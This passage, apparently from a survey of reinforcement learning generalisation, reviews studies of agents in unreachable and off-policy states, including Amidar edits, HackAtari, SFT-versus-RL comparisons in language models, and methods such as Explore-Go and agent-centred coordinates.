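Ghosh and colleagues showed this problem in practice with a guessing game based on pictures of clothing. The agent sees one picture and guesses its category until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. The picture stays the same throughout the episode, so every state with a new picture is unreachable. An agent trained with deep Q-learning always made the same guess for the same picture, so if its first guess was wrong, it repeated the mistake at every step.

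Suppose the evidence gives a new picture a 60 percent chance of being a shirt, 30 percent of being a coat and 10 percent of being a dress. There are then three ways to guess:

- An agent that always guesses "shirt" is right immediately 60 percent of the time. In the other 40 percent of cases, it loses a point at every step and never finishes.
- An agent that remembers its mistakes tries shirt, coat and dress in that order. It loses an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 points.
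- An agent without memory does best by guessing at random. If it guesses label i with probability qᵢ, and that label has probability pᵢ of being correct, the average loss is Σ pᵢ/qᵢ − 1. This is smallest when each qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Here the agent would guess shirt 47 percent of the time, coat 33 percent and dress 19 percent, and lose about 1.7 points.

All three strategies can be perfect on the training pictures, because the agent knows every label there and never needs a second guess. In the experiment, variants that guessed at random or by elimination after a first mistake performed the same as the original agent in training but much better on new pictures. The same reasoning fits the loops that Charniak's Q-learning agents got stuck in when given new goals. An agent that always makes the same move in the same state cannot escape a loop once it returns to an earlier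 state.

The best policy in an epistemic POMDP generally uses memory, and the best policy without memory may need to act randomly. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a reliable substitute, because the agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain. In a familiar maze, for example, random moves waste time.

To approximate this, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalised each one for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four makes likely. With 200 training levels per game, their method, LEEP, had higher test returns than PPO in three of four Procgen games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's return in new mazes fell during training until it was lower than the untrained policy's. LEEP's return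 did not decline in this way.

### Network outputs far from the training data

Researchers have also studied what networks compute on inputs far from all their training data. Most of this work concerns supervised learning, but the same kinds of network produce an agent's action scores and value estimates.

Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. These networks compute functions made of straight pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. The proof assumes an extremely wide network and very small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various sizes, the outputs became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range.

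Suppose a network learns the function x² from examples between −3 and 3. The slope at x = 3 is 6, so beyond that point the network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6, it outputs about 27 when the correct answer is 36, and the error keeps growing. Value estimates that keep growing must also be wrong eventually, because returns are bounded when rewards are bounded and discounted. For example, if no reward is greater than 1 and the discount rate is 0.9, no return can exceed 10.

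Xu and colleagues also proved that such a network can learn a linear function correctly everywhere if its training data cover all directions from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input feature had the same value in all training examples. A constant feature like this is common with unreachable states. If friction is always 0.5 in training, a network can fit the data equally well by using the friction reading or by adding a constant, but these solutions give different outputs when friction changes.

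With high-dimensional inputs such as images, a network's outputs often move towards a constant instead as the inputs become less familiar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reported this pattern after testing image and text networks on eight datasets with various changes to the inputs. The constant was close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms largely determined the output. The pattern did not hold in some cases, including images altered on purpose to fool the network.

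Whether this constant is a safe choice depends on what the network predicts. In one task, a correct label earned 1, a wrong label earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same label earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. Networks that predicted the reward for each option abstained more often as the images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training data.

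Kang and colleagues left Q-learning and policy gradient methods for future work, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to reinforcement learning agents. A constant output would not be enough for most tasks that require a sequence of decisions. In the small grid, for example, an agent that had the same output in every cell and always chose the top-scoring move would keep moving in one direction until it hit a wall, unless the goal was in its path.

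Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) later argued in *Exactness at Inference* that the two patterns occur in different kinds of network. Unlimited growth occurs in networks with low-dimensional inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalization (a step that rescales the signals inside the network). Softmax outputs are probabilities, so they cannot grow without limit, and normalization also restricts the signals.

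They also showed that the result for ReLU does not carry over to other activation functions in an obvious way. When Rocha and colleagues trained 15 networks with the smooth activation GELU on x², the outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side, but these networks combined units that faced opposite ways. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² was 9 at the edge of the training range.

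Normalization can limit a network's outputs far from its training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks at the end of training. It proves that, for common networks without normalization, some training sets make the average output grow without limit far from the data. A single normalization layer anywhere in the network keeps this average bounded for every training set. Networks of finite width behaved similarly in the paper's experiments.

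This guarantee depends on how gradient descent trains the network, because a good fit to the data does not by itself bound the outputs. Ziomek and colleagues showed that a network with a normalization layer can still have weights that fit the training data as well as possible but produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Even a bounded output can be wrong.

We can infer little from these results about unreachable states that look almost the same as training states. If one doorway in Four Rooms moves by a single cell, only a small part of the image changes. The network's output may hardly change either, even if the agent now needs a different route.

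## What tests in unreachable states have found

A trained agent rarely leaves its usual routes, so an evaluator has to place it somewhere else. The evaluator can produce off-policy states by running a different policy in the same environment, but has to change the environment to produce unreachable ones, which makes it harder to tell whether the test is fair.

### Starting an agent off its usual route

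Witty and colleagues described three ways to produce off-policy states. The evaluator can let the agent play normally for a while and then force it to make random moves, or have a person or another trained agent play the first part of the game. Their own tests used 10 or 20 random moves, four people who played 30 games each, and five differently trained agents that supplied starting positions for one another. Random moves may end the game before the test begins. Another agent may follow much the same route as the one under test, in which case the new start is not off-policy.

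Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) ran a larger test of swapping agents in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*. They trained ten agents for each combination of four simulated robots and four algorithms, 160 agents in total. Each agent produced 200 runs, and the researchers took five states from each of its 100 best runs. Other agents had to continue from these states. An agent failed if the simulator ended the episode early, typically because the robot had fallen.

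The table shows how often agents failed from states produced by other agents trained with the same algorithm. The figures in brackets are the failure rates of the agents that produced the states. SAC and TD3 are actor-critic methods for continuous actions.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% (0.9%) | 60.5% (0.6%) | 81.6% (3.9%) |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 26.9% (0.8%) | 36.9% (0.3%) | 70.1% (0.0%) |
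| Hopper (one leg) | 32.6% (0.4%) | 19.8% (0.5%) | 56.5% (0.9%) |
| Ant (four legs) | 2.7% (0.6%) | 10.0% (1.1%) | 3.5% (1.0%) |

Each agent balanced its robot by holding a particular posture, which differed even between agents trained with the same algorithm. To take over, an agent had to bring the robot into its own posture without letting it fall. This was easy with the four-legged Ant and hard with the Humanoid.

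The SAC agents' value estimates partly predicted failure. When the agents took over a Humanoid from other SAC agents, their estimates averaged 103 in states where they went on to fail and 305 where they succeeded, compared with 590 in their own usual states. Lan and colleagues used these estimates in training by restarting some episodes from states the agent had visited earlier, favoring those to which it now assigned low value. This cut the Humanoid failure rate from 38.0 to 5.8 percent.

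All of these states are reachable, because another agent reached them in the same environment. The test therefore measures interpolation. Missing contexts also don't explain the failures, since every agent could in principle have practised in these states.

### Editing the environment fairly

Witty and colleagues distinguished two kinds of edit for creating unreachable states. An evaluator can add or remove an object, or change a property of an existing one, such as its position. They recommended making one change at a time, because a state from another agent's run differs from the usual ones in many ways, and an evaluator can't tell which difference caused a failure. The method of editing depends on the environment. Witty and colleagues wrote an adjustable copy of Amidar. Other researchers overwrite values in an Atari game's memory, and those who test language models can write a new prompt.

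One objection to such tests is that success after an edit may depend on information the agent could not have. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) proposes, as a minimum standard, that at least one policy should be optimal in every training and test environment. Supervised learning normally meets this standard, because a picture of a dog has the same correct label in the training and test sets. In reinforcement learning, a hidden change can violate it, as with the pendulums whose length the agent could not observe.

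The paper's remedy is to show the policy what has changed, or to give it a history from which it can infer the change. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames, which is a short history of this kind.

A recent experiment shows how much the input matters. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained world models, which predict the results of actions, in one room of a Four Rooms environment and tested them in the others. When the input was the agent's position and direction, prediction errors grew in the new rooms. They grew much less when the input was the distance to nearby obstacles. Some of the first model's errors were unavoidable, since a position does not reveal where the walls of a new room are. (The experiment measured prediction error, not return.)

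The principle of unchanged optimality rules out contradictory tests, but it does not guarantee that a test is reasonable. If none of the test inputs occurs in training, a single policy can usually be optimal in both environments, because a large enough table could hold the correct action for every input. Suppose a new version of the small grid shows two unfamiliar symbols, and the same one always marks the goal. A policy of moving to the goal symbol satisfies the principle, but the agent cannot learn from training which symbol that is. A milder form of the problem arises in CoinRun when someone moves a coin that was always at the far right in training.

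An evaluator therefore needs another reason to expect good behaviour. For this, the Amidar study compared its agents with agents trained directly on the edited boards, and the later Atari study compared its agents with human players. The language-model studies stated the new rule in the prompt.

### The Amidar study

Witty and colleagues tested a deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learning agent that uses a deep neural network. It had three refinements that were state of the art in 2018. The agent received the last four greyscale frames and chose among five movement actions. Every ordinary game began from the same position, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable. The agent's training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

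The researchers made five edits, each before the game began. They also trained a separate comparison agent on each kind of edited board. The last column gives that agent's average reward as a percentage of the ordinary agent's reward in the ordinary game.

| Edit | Change to the board | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|
| Added line | One new vertical track segment in a random place | 94% |
| Shifted enemy | One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
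| Removed enemies | One to four of the five enemies taken away | 14% |
| Filled lines | One to four segments marked as already covered | 77% |
| Moved player | Player placed on a random free tile, not next to an enemy | 90% |

All five edits produce unreachable starting states. The agent can return to reachable states after lines are filled or the player is moved, but generally not after the other three edits.

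The ordinary agent did worst with filled lines and a moved player. In many of these games, it mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had covered a single segment. In one example, Witty and colleagues marked just one segment as covered, and the agent's reward fell roughly tenfold.

The agent's value estimates also did not reflect how badly it would do. In the ordinary game, they were close to the true values, with small errors in both directions. In off-policy and unreachable states, they were consistently too high, and the overestimates were largest where the agent earned least. This pattern arises partly because the error is the estimated return minus the actual return, so if the estimate stays the same while the actual return falls, the error grows by the same amount. But accurate estimates would have fallen with the actual return, so the agent failed the accuracy condition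 as well as the near-optimality condition.

Witty and colleagues then used the activations in the network's last layer to measure how far each test state was from the training states. Filling lines and moving the player produced the most distant states and the worst results. The network evidently represented these boards differently from familiar ones, but still chose poor actions.

### Training time, network size and random openings

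The researchers also varied the agent's training to see whether they could reduce the failures:

- **Training time.** They saved copies of the agent after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions. Longer training raised the reward in the ordinary game, but the earlier copies did slightly better on edited boards.
- **Network size.** Halving the fully connected layers helped more than any other reduction in size. Removing the last convolutional layer also helped, especially when the edit involved enemies.
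- **Random openings.** Starting every training game with 50 random actions helped most. It almost doubled the agent's reward after human starts and after all five edits. With a shifted enemy, the agent came close to the comparison agent that had trained on such boards.

The random openings improved performance in unreachable states, even though they could only lead to reachable ones. In their Four Rooms experiments, Weltevrede and colleagues likewise found that longer exploration improved performance in new doorway layouts.

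Witty and colleagues also tested whether agents that extrapolated better had learned more reusable visual features. They froze the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network for 25 million steps against enemies with a new movement rule. The agents with random openings extrapolated better but were not consistently better at this new task, so good extrapolation did not reliably indicate that an agent's features would transfer.

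### What the comparison agents establish

The five Amidar edits are visible on the screen, so a single policy could be optimal on both ordinary and edited boards. For four of the edits, the comparison agents show that the same training method can find a good policy. They earned between 74 and 94 percent of the ordinary agent's usual reward, so a fall to a tenth of that reward cannot be due to a harder board. A drop of a quarter with a shifted enemy would be less informative, because the comparison agent for that edit earned only 74 percent.

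The result for removed enemies differs from the others because an agent trained on these boards earned only 14 percent of the usual reward. Taken alone, this figure would undermine any conclusion from the ordinary agent's performance there, since a low score might mean that the edited game offers little reward or that this kind of agent cannot learn it.

The rules of the game rule out the first explanation. In the ordinary version, the enemies follow their timetable whatever the player does, and the game has no other randomness. Moves that avoid all five enemies also avoid any smaller group of them, so the ordinary agent could repeat its usual moves and earn at least its usual reward. The best possible return is no lower than before, so the 14 percent must reflect poor learning.

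An ordinary agent that scores badly on boards with fewer enemies is therefore still not near-optimal, but the cause is less clear. The comparison agent also did badly despite plenty of experience with these boards, so inexperience with them cannot be the whole explanation.

The same reasoning makes the result for filled lines stronger. An agent that repeated its usual moves would lose only the reward for the segments already covered, which is one segment out of 88 in the example with the tenfold drop. Even the comparison agent's 77 percent probably understates what is possible on such boards, since another policy may do better.

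Witty and colleagues published a journal version in *Applied AI Letters* in 2021, with Kaleigh Clary as an additional author. Its abstract keeps the three kinds of state and the conclusion that the agents made poor decisions after small changes. It adds that the analysis focuses on DQNs. The experiments therefore do not show how other kinds of agent would behave. The definition is still in use. Mohammedalamen, in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, relates it to overgeneralization in tasks where the agent cannot always observe its reward, and trains agents to act cautiously in such cases.

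### Atari games made easier

Witty and colleagues tested only one kind of agent on one game, Amidar. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, applied a similar method to many games and several algorithms. Their software, HackAtari, edits a game's memory while the game is running and offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. Most variations are meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They chose these because failure in a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty, whereas failure in an easier one suggests that the agent never learned the game in the intended way.

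In Pong, for example, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier research found that agents rely on this cue. In one HackAtari variation, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball is as easy to see as before, but agents that rely on the opponent's paddle do worse.

The researchers tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. Most of the agents came from public collections, and all had trained for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second. Every algorithm did significantly worse on the variations overall. IMPALA, an actor-critic method with a more complex network than the others, still had a superhuman average score on the edited games. But in a closer comparison of 15 games, its score fell by more than half in 10, and the scores of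 the other pixel-based agents fell further.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected them. The best of these agents, which uses decision trees, lost less than 30 percent of its score in 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops.

### The comparison with human players

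About 130 people took part in the human comparison. Each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played one variation of it for 15 minutes. Their scores rose sharply in 11 of the 15 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, though less than the agents' scores did.

Neither of the two exceptions simply made the game easier. The Bank Heist variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, but gives a larger reward for each robbery. The Ms. Pac-Man variation has a different maze, and the researchers suggested that players were tired or had learned a safe route that no longer worked.

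These results are good evidence that most of the edited games are not harder for people, but they don't measure how common the agents' failures are. The researchers picked 15 variations where most agents did worse and where they expected people to do as well or better. The participants could also keep learning while they played the variation, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. And people already know that a stationary car is easier to avoid than a moving one.

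### Which edited games test extrapolation

HackAtari's variations change the games in very different ways, and some do not test extrapolation as Witty and colleagues define it, which requires the rules to stay the same. The table classifies six variations. The third column shows whether each one leaves the rules unchanged. The last column shows whether an agent that receives the last four frames can detect the change, which matters for the principle of unchanged optimality.

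| Game | Edit | Same rules? | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Shields moved one or three pixels to the right | Yes | Yes |
| Ms. Pac-Man | New maze | Yes | Yes |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | Yes, if the rules cover boards without them | Yes |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | No | Yes |
| Pong | Opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | No | Yes |
| River Raid | Player can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles | No | Not before the player tries to shoot |

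The first three variations produce unreachable states because no action moves the shields, redraws the maze or prevents enemies from appearing. The other three change how the game works, so they test transfer unless the state includes the current rule.

The first five variations can satisfy the principle of unchanged optimality. In Freeway, for example, a policy could wait for gaps when the cars move and walk straight across when they don't. The River Raid variation may not satisfy it, because the same screen can require shooting in the original game and dodging in the variation, and the agent learns which version it is playing only when a shot fails. An agent with a longer memory could adapt after that, but one that sees only four frames may soon forget that the shot failed.

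An average over all the variations therefore mixes extrapolation with adaptation to new rules. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes tests with a new map, a new mode and a new game. A new map tests robustness under fixed rules, while a new mode may change the objectives, the opponents or the rules. According to the survey, these should not be treated as levels of difficulty, since a new mode can change the rules substantially, while two different games may share familiar controls and objectives.

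### Language models with a new rule in the prompt

An evaluator testing a language model can change a rule and state the change in the prompt. Like any new prompt, this produces unreachable states, although the model may have read about similar rules in pretraining.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as stated in the prompt. In a second task, the model followed instructions to navigate a city. It used compass directions such as "north" in training and had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test.

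The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter model that had already had some SFT, then trained it further with either reinforcement learning or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table also includes two visual changes that left the rules the same.

| Task | New in the test | Start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
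| Cards as images | Card values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation as text | Direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images | Direction words | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images | Colour of the suits | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation with images | Cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance in all six tests, and SFT made it worse. But the gains with new card values were small, and the model still failed in about 85 percent of those games. The navigation figures for new direction words are accuracies for single steps. If errors were independent and the model could not retry, a model with 91.8 percent accuracy per step would complete a 20-step route only about 18 percent of the time.

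The result also depended on repeated attempts. After a wrong answer, the model received feedback from a checking program and could try again. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate with new card values by 6.0 percentage points with up to ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points with a single attempt and the same amount of computation.

Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could not improve a model that had no initial SFT, because its answers were too disorganised. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the training rule to new prompts, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

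These tests satisfy the principle of unchanged optimality because a policy that reads and applies the rule can be optimal with both sets of card values. They are also reasonable in the stronger sense, since the model does not have to guess what has changed.

### Memorised prompts

Part of the difference between the two methods came from the training prompts. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training puzzles had a 6 by 6 grid, one box and the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". Some test prompts gave the commands new names, such as 1 for "up". Other tests had a 10 by 10 grid, two boxes or both. No move in Sokoban can rename a command, enlarge the grid or add a box, so all of these test states are unreachable.

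The table shows success rates in Sokoban for models based on Qwen, an open language model. The model in the last row learned by imitating examples that included written reasoning, and its training prompts used random words as commands.

| Training | Training version | Numbers as commands | Mixed symbols as commands | Larger grid | Two boxes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
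| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 55% | 34% | 36% | 10% |
| SFT with reasoning and varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 74% | 58% | 40% |

To find out why the first model failed with new commands, Lin and colleagues built a test in which the prompt gave the new names but the environment accepted only the old ones. The first model solved 93 percent of these puzzles. It had failed earlier because it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training, not because it could not solve the puzzles. The test deliberately breaks the principle of unchanged optimality, because a model that follows the instructions has to fail.

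The model trained by reinforcement learning also did worse when the commands changed, and much worse on harder puzzles. With a larger grid, it did worse than the model that had only imitated answers. In the card game, its success rate fell from 93 percent to between 80 and 87 percent when the face cards had new values, and to 22 percent with five cards instead of four. SFT with reasoning and varied prompts did better than reinforcement learning in every test except the five-card game with a model based on Llama, where reinforcement learning reached 37 percent and SFT reached 23 percent.

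However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the experiment didn't test reinforcement learning with varied prompts, which might have done better too. The worked examples for SFT also came from another model that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. The results do show that SFT on fixed prompts is a weak baseline.

### Results from 2026

Later work supports the view that training data explain much of the difference. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons varied widely in their conditions. For instance, Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and many studies used small or early models.

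Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, controlled for the amount of data when comparing reinforcement learning with SFT. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did less well. But reinforcement learning generates eight attempts per problem, and SFT generalised about as well when it used the same number of attempts, about 138,000 in total. SFT did better still when 90 percent of the attempts came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10 percent from a larger model.

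Here too, most of the best imitation data came from reinforcement learning. The result suggests that a model can gain much of the benefit by imitation, but not that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The tests also covered new subjects, so they do not directly contradict the results with changed rules.

Other studies still find an advantage for reinforcement learning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the internal features of language models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after reinforcement learning. SFT quickly introduced highly specialised features, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the original model's features. The researchers also identified a small set of features that affected performance across tasks. Disabling these features made the model trained by reinforcement learning perform worse, and amplifying them in the original model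 improved its performance on unseen tasks.

*Wan-R1* (2026) reports a similar advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT in a video model that solves mazes. In three-dimensional mazes with unfamiliar textures, the model trained by reinforcement learning produced an exactly correct path in 79.2 percent of cases, compared with 43.1 and 50.0 percent in the two scores given for SFT. After training on a single type of maze, it also solved every test maze of three other types. No move can change a maze's texture or type, so the test mazes are unreachable from the training mazes. Changing the texture clearly satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality, because the correct path stays the same.

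In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a test with a longer series of decisions. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, which processes images and text, to play the video game Super Mario Land. An episode often takes more than 100 decisions, and the model sees only the current frame and a fixed set of instructions. On the first five levels, the trained model got about six times as far as the original model. It also improved consistently in new situations within the game and in related games. States in another game are certainly unreachable during training, but a later level of the same game is unreachable only if training episodes always end before the agent can enter it.

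## What helps a policy extrapolate

A high training return does not determine what a policy does in unreachable states. A method that improves behaviour there must add an assumption connecting those states to reachable ones, for example that a task works the same way in every direction, or that a small change in gravity has a small effect. The methods below add different assumptions, and each can fail when its assumption is false.

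### Drawing actions at random

Charniak made a series of mostly cumulative changes to the agents in the 7 by 7 grid. The table shows the percentage of test games, all with new goals, that the agents completed, averaged over 20 runs.

| Training instances | Q-learning | REINFORCE | With agent-centred coordinates | With symmetry as well | With more varied moves as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 28 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
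| 8 | 7 | 24 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 88 | 97 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 62 | 91 | 96 |
| 1 | 7 | 18 | 35 | 89 | 94 |

The Q-learning agents failed mainly because of the loops described earlier. An agent that always takes the highest-valued move can go back and forth between two cells until the game ends, even if its estimates are good everywhere else.

REINFORCE agents draw their moves from learned probabilities, so they eventually leave a loop of two bad moves. If each bad move has a probability of 90 percent, the chance of making only those moves is 35 percent over 10 moves and about 0.5 percent over 50.

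Charniak concluded that policy gradient methods extrapolate better than Q-learning, but the comparison changes both the learning method and how the agent chooses its moves. In a footnote, Charniak reports that Q-learning also extrapolated much better when the agent chose its moves at random, favouring those with higher values. Charniak left these runs out because the agents behaved in odd ways that were hard to explain. The rise from 5 to 28 percent may therefore be due more to random moves than to REINFORCE.

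Even 28 percent is poor, since an agent that moves at random completes about 80 percent of games. The REINFORCE agents had learned a little about walls. With 16 training instances, they assigned 12 percent of their probability to clearly wrong moves, compared with about 22 percent for an untrained policy.

Random moves help only if the agent can recover from a bad one. It can in the small grid, but not on a path beside a cliff, where one wrong step ends the episode.

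### Agent-centred coordinates

Charniak's network has a single layer, so its score for each move is a sum of contributions from the cells of the board. Only the agent and the goal change places, which means the score has a simple form:

score = constant + contribution of the agent's cell + contribution of the goal's cell

This form can represent a perfect policy. For instance, the score for "right" could be the goal's column minus the agent's column, with similar scores for the other moves. But if a cell never holds the goal in training, the contribution from a goal in that cell is only a by-product of other updates. That contribution is also the same wherever the agent stands, so it cannot by itself steer the agent towards the new goal from every side. Charniak observed that agents trained on one goal kept heading for it after the goal had moved.

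In agent-centred coordinates, the agent is always in the middle of the input. The input array must be 11 by 11 cells to show the whole board from any position, which raises the number of weights from 392 to 968. But a wall directly to the agent's left always appears in the same input cell, so an agent that learns not to walk into the wall at one place on the left edge has learned this for the whole edge.

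The same holds for the goal. In both boards below, the goal is one cell up and two cells to the right of the agent.

```
Training state       Test state
# # # # # # #        # # # # # # #
# . . . G . #        # . . . . . #
# . A . . . #        # . . . . . #
# . . . . . #        # . . . . . #
# . . . . . #        # . . . . G #
# . . . . . #        # . . A . . #
# # # # # # #        # # # # # # #
```

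The test state is unreachable from the training state. In agent-centred coordinates, however, the goal is in the same input cell in both states and contributes the same amount to the scores. The test input still matches the training input only in part, because the outer walls appear in different places.

Since the grid has no inner walls, the best move depends only on the goal's position relative to the agent. With a single training goal in the centre of the grid, the relative positions in the 24 reachable states also occur in 312 of the 576 unreachable ones. With the training goal in a corner instead, the relative positions in the reachable states occur in only 176 unreachable ones.

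Charniak then built rotation and mirror symmetry into the network. The network has weights for only a triangular section of the board and reuses them, rotated and flipped, for the rest, so learning to move left to a goal also improves moving down to one. A single training goal in a corner now covers every relative position up to rotation and reflection, and so all 576 unreachable states. A central goal still covers only 312, because it is never more than two rows or two columns away in training.

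These two changes had by far the largest effects. With 16 training instances, agents with both changes completed every test game and took an average of only 0.14 more moves than necessary. With one instance, they completed 89 percent of the games and took an average of 1.49 extra moves. The test was easy in one respect, because the designer knew that the grid was symmetric.

Suppose instead that the floor slopes, so each move down carries the agent two cells. If the goal is in the centre, an agent in the cell left of the goal should move right, but an agent in the cell above the goal would slide past it by moving down. The two boards are rotations of each other, so the symmetric network has to treat these moves alike and gets one of them wrong.

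### Wider experience of reachable states

When two moves are equally good, REINFORCE tends to settle on one, so the agent sees fewer states. To make agents see more of the training environment, Charniak added a training term that favoured more even choices (last column of the table). With one training instance, completion rose from 89 to 94 percent, but the average number of unnecessary moves rose from 1.49 to 3.39. With 16 instances, the average difference in probability between two equally good moves fell only from 0.81 to 0.65.

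Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) tried to widen the agent's experience more directly in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. According to Weltevrede and colleagues, many copies of the agent collect experience in parallel, each exploring a different amount, and some keep exploring until training ends. Jiang and colleagues argued that this can help even in unreachable states, because a network may represent such a state much like a reachable one.

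The difficulty, as in the earlier experiment with random moves in Four Rooms, is that exploration can make value estimates less accurate. Explore-Go, the method of Weltevrede and colleagues, aims to avoid this. Each training episode has three steps:

1. The method draws a random number k between 0 and a maximum K.
2. The agent explores for k moves and ignores the task's rewards. The main policy does not train on these moves.
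3. The agent then treats its current state as the start of the episode, and trains as usual on what follows.

The agent practises the task from many reachable states and follows its own policy from each, which should correct its value estimates for the states it visits. For algorithms such as PPO, which learn from their current policy's actions, this only changes the distribution of starting states.

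Weltevrede and colleagues tested Explore-Go in Four Rooms with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts. Episodes lasted at most 100 moves, and K was 50. Over 20 training runs with different random seeds, Explore-Go improved test performance with both deep Q-learning and PPO. Exploratory moves counted towards each agent's total, so the Explore-Go agents did better despite training on less data.

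The researchers also compared Explore-Go with an agent using the part of Jiang and colleagues' method that keeps exploration going throughout training. That agent tried a larger share of the possible moves in reachable states, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse than Explore-Go in the test contexts. Raising the exploration level of the ordinary agent gave a similar result. When the researchers let Explore-Go train on its exploratory moves too, its value errors grew and its test performance fell.

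This pattern suggests that accurate values matter as well as wide coverage, although Weltevrede and colleagues say their results do not fully separate the two. The comparison also left out the parts of Jiang and colleagues' method that use several value estimates to guide exploration, so it does not show that Explore-Go beats the complete method.

Explore-Go's results in other environments were mixed. In a first-person maze, agents trained with four possible goal positions and tested with 14 did clearly better with Explore-Go. In two simulated robot tasks, the gain was slight and statistically doubtful when the agent received the robot's exact state. When the agent received camera images instead, the gain was clear in only one of the two tasks.

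Explore-Go assumes that rules which hold across the reachable states also hold beyond them. The random opening moves in Amidar, which improved play on edited boards, rest on the same assumption. The assumption fails if every reachable state shares a misleading feature. For example, in the small grid with one goal in the top left corner, an agent can practise from all 24 cells and still learn to go to the top left corner rather than to the goal.

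### Fewer abstract states

An agent that acts on its complete history keeps encountering histories that could not have occurred in training, so it may do better by remembering less. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) analysed this idea in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent uses an abstraction, a function that sorts histories into groups called abstract states, and acts the same way for all histories in a group.

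The main example resembles the children's game of "hot and cold". An agent on an infinite grid looks for a hidden goal, and after each move it learns only whether it got warmer (closer) or colder (farther). Episodes start at most three steps from the goal in training and up to 50 steps away in testing. A test episode can begin with ten warm signals in a row, which is impossible in training, so its complete history is unreachable.

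The abstraction keeps only the last k moves and their signals. With four moves and two signals, there are 8ᵏ possible sequences, which is 64 for k = 2, 4,096 for k = 4 and about 17 million for k = 8. The researchers listed every sequence that could occur within a fixed number of moves from the training starts and, for each one, counted how often each move was the best next move. In the test, the agent chose each move with probability proportional to its count. If the current sequence was not on the list, the agent moved at random.

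When the agent started 50 steps from the goal, it made the fewest mistakes if it remembered four steps. One or two steps were often too few to show which way to go. The more steps it remembered beyond four, the more often it met sequences missing from the list. The researchers had listed the sequences exhaustively, so these failures were not due to too little training from the original starts.

Mustakim and Lehnert also proved a limit on how much return an agent can lose in the test compared with the best policy:

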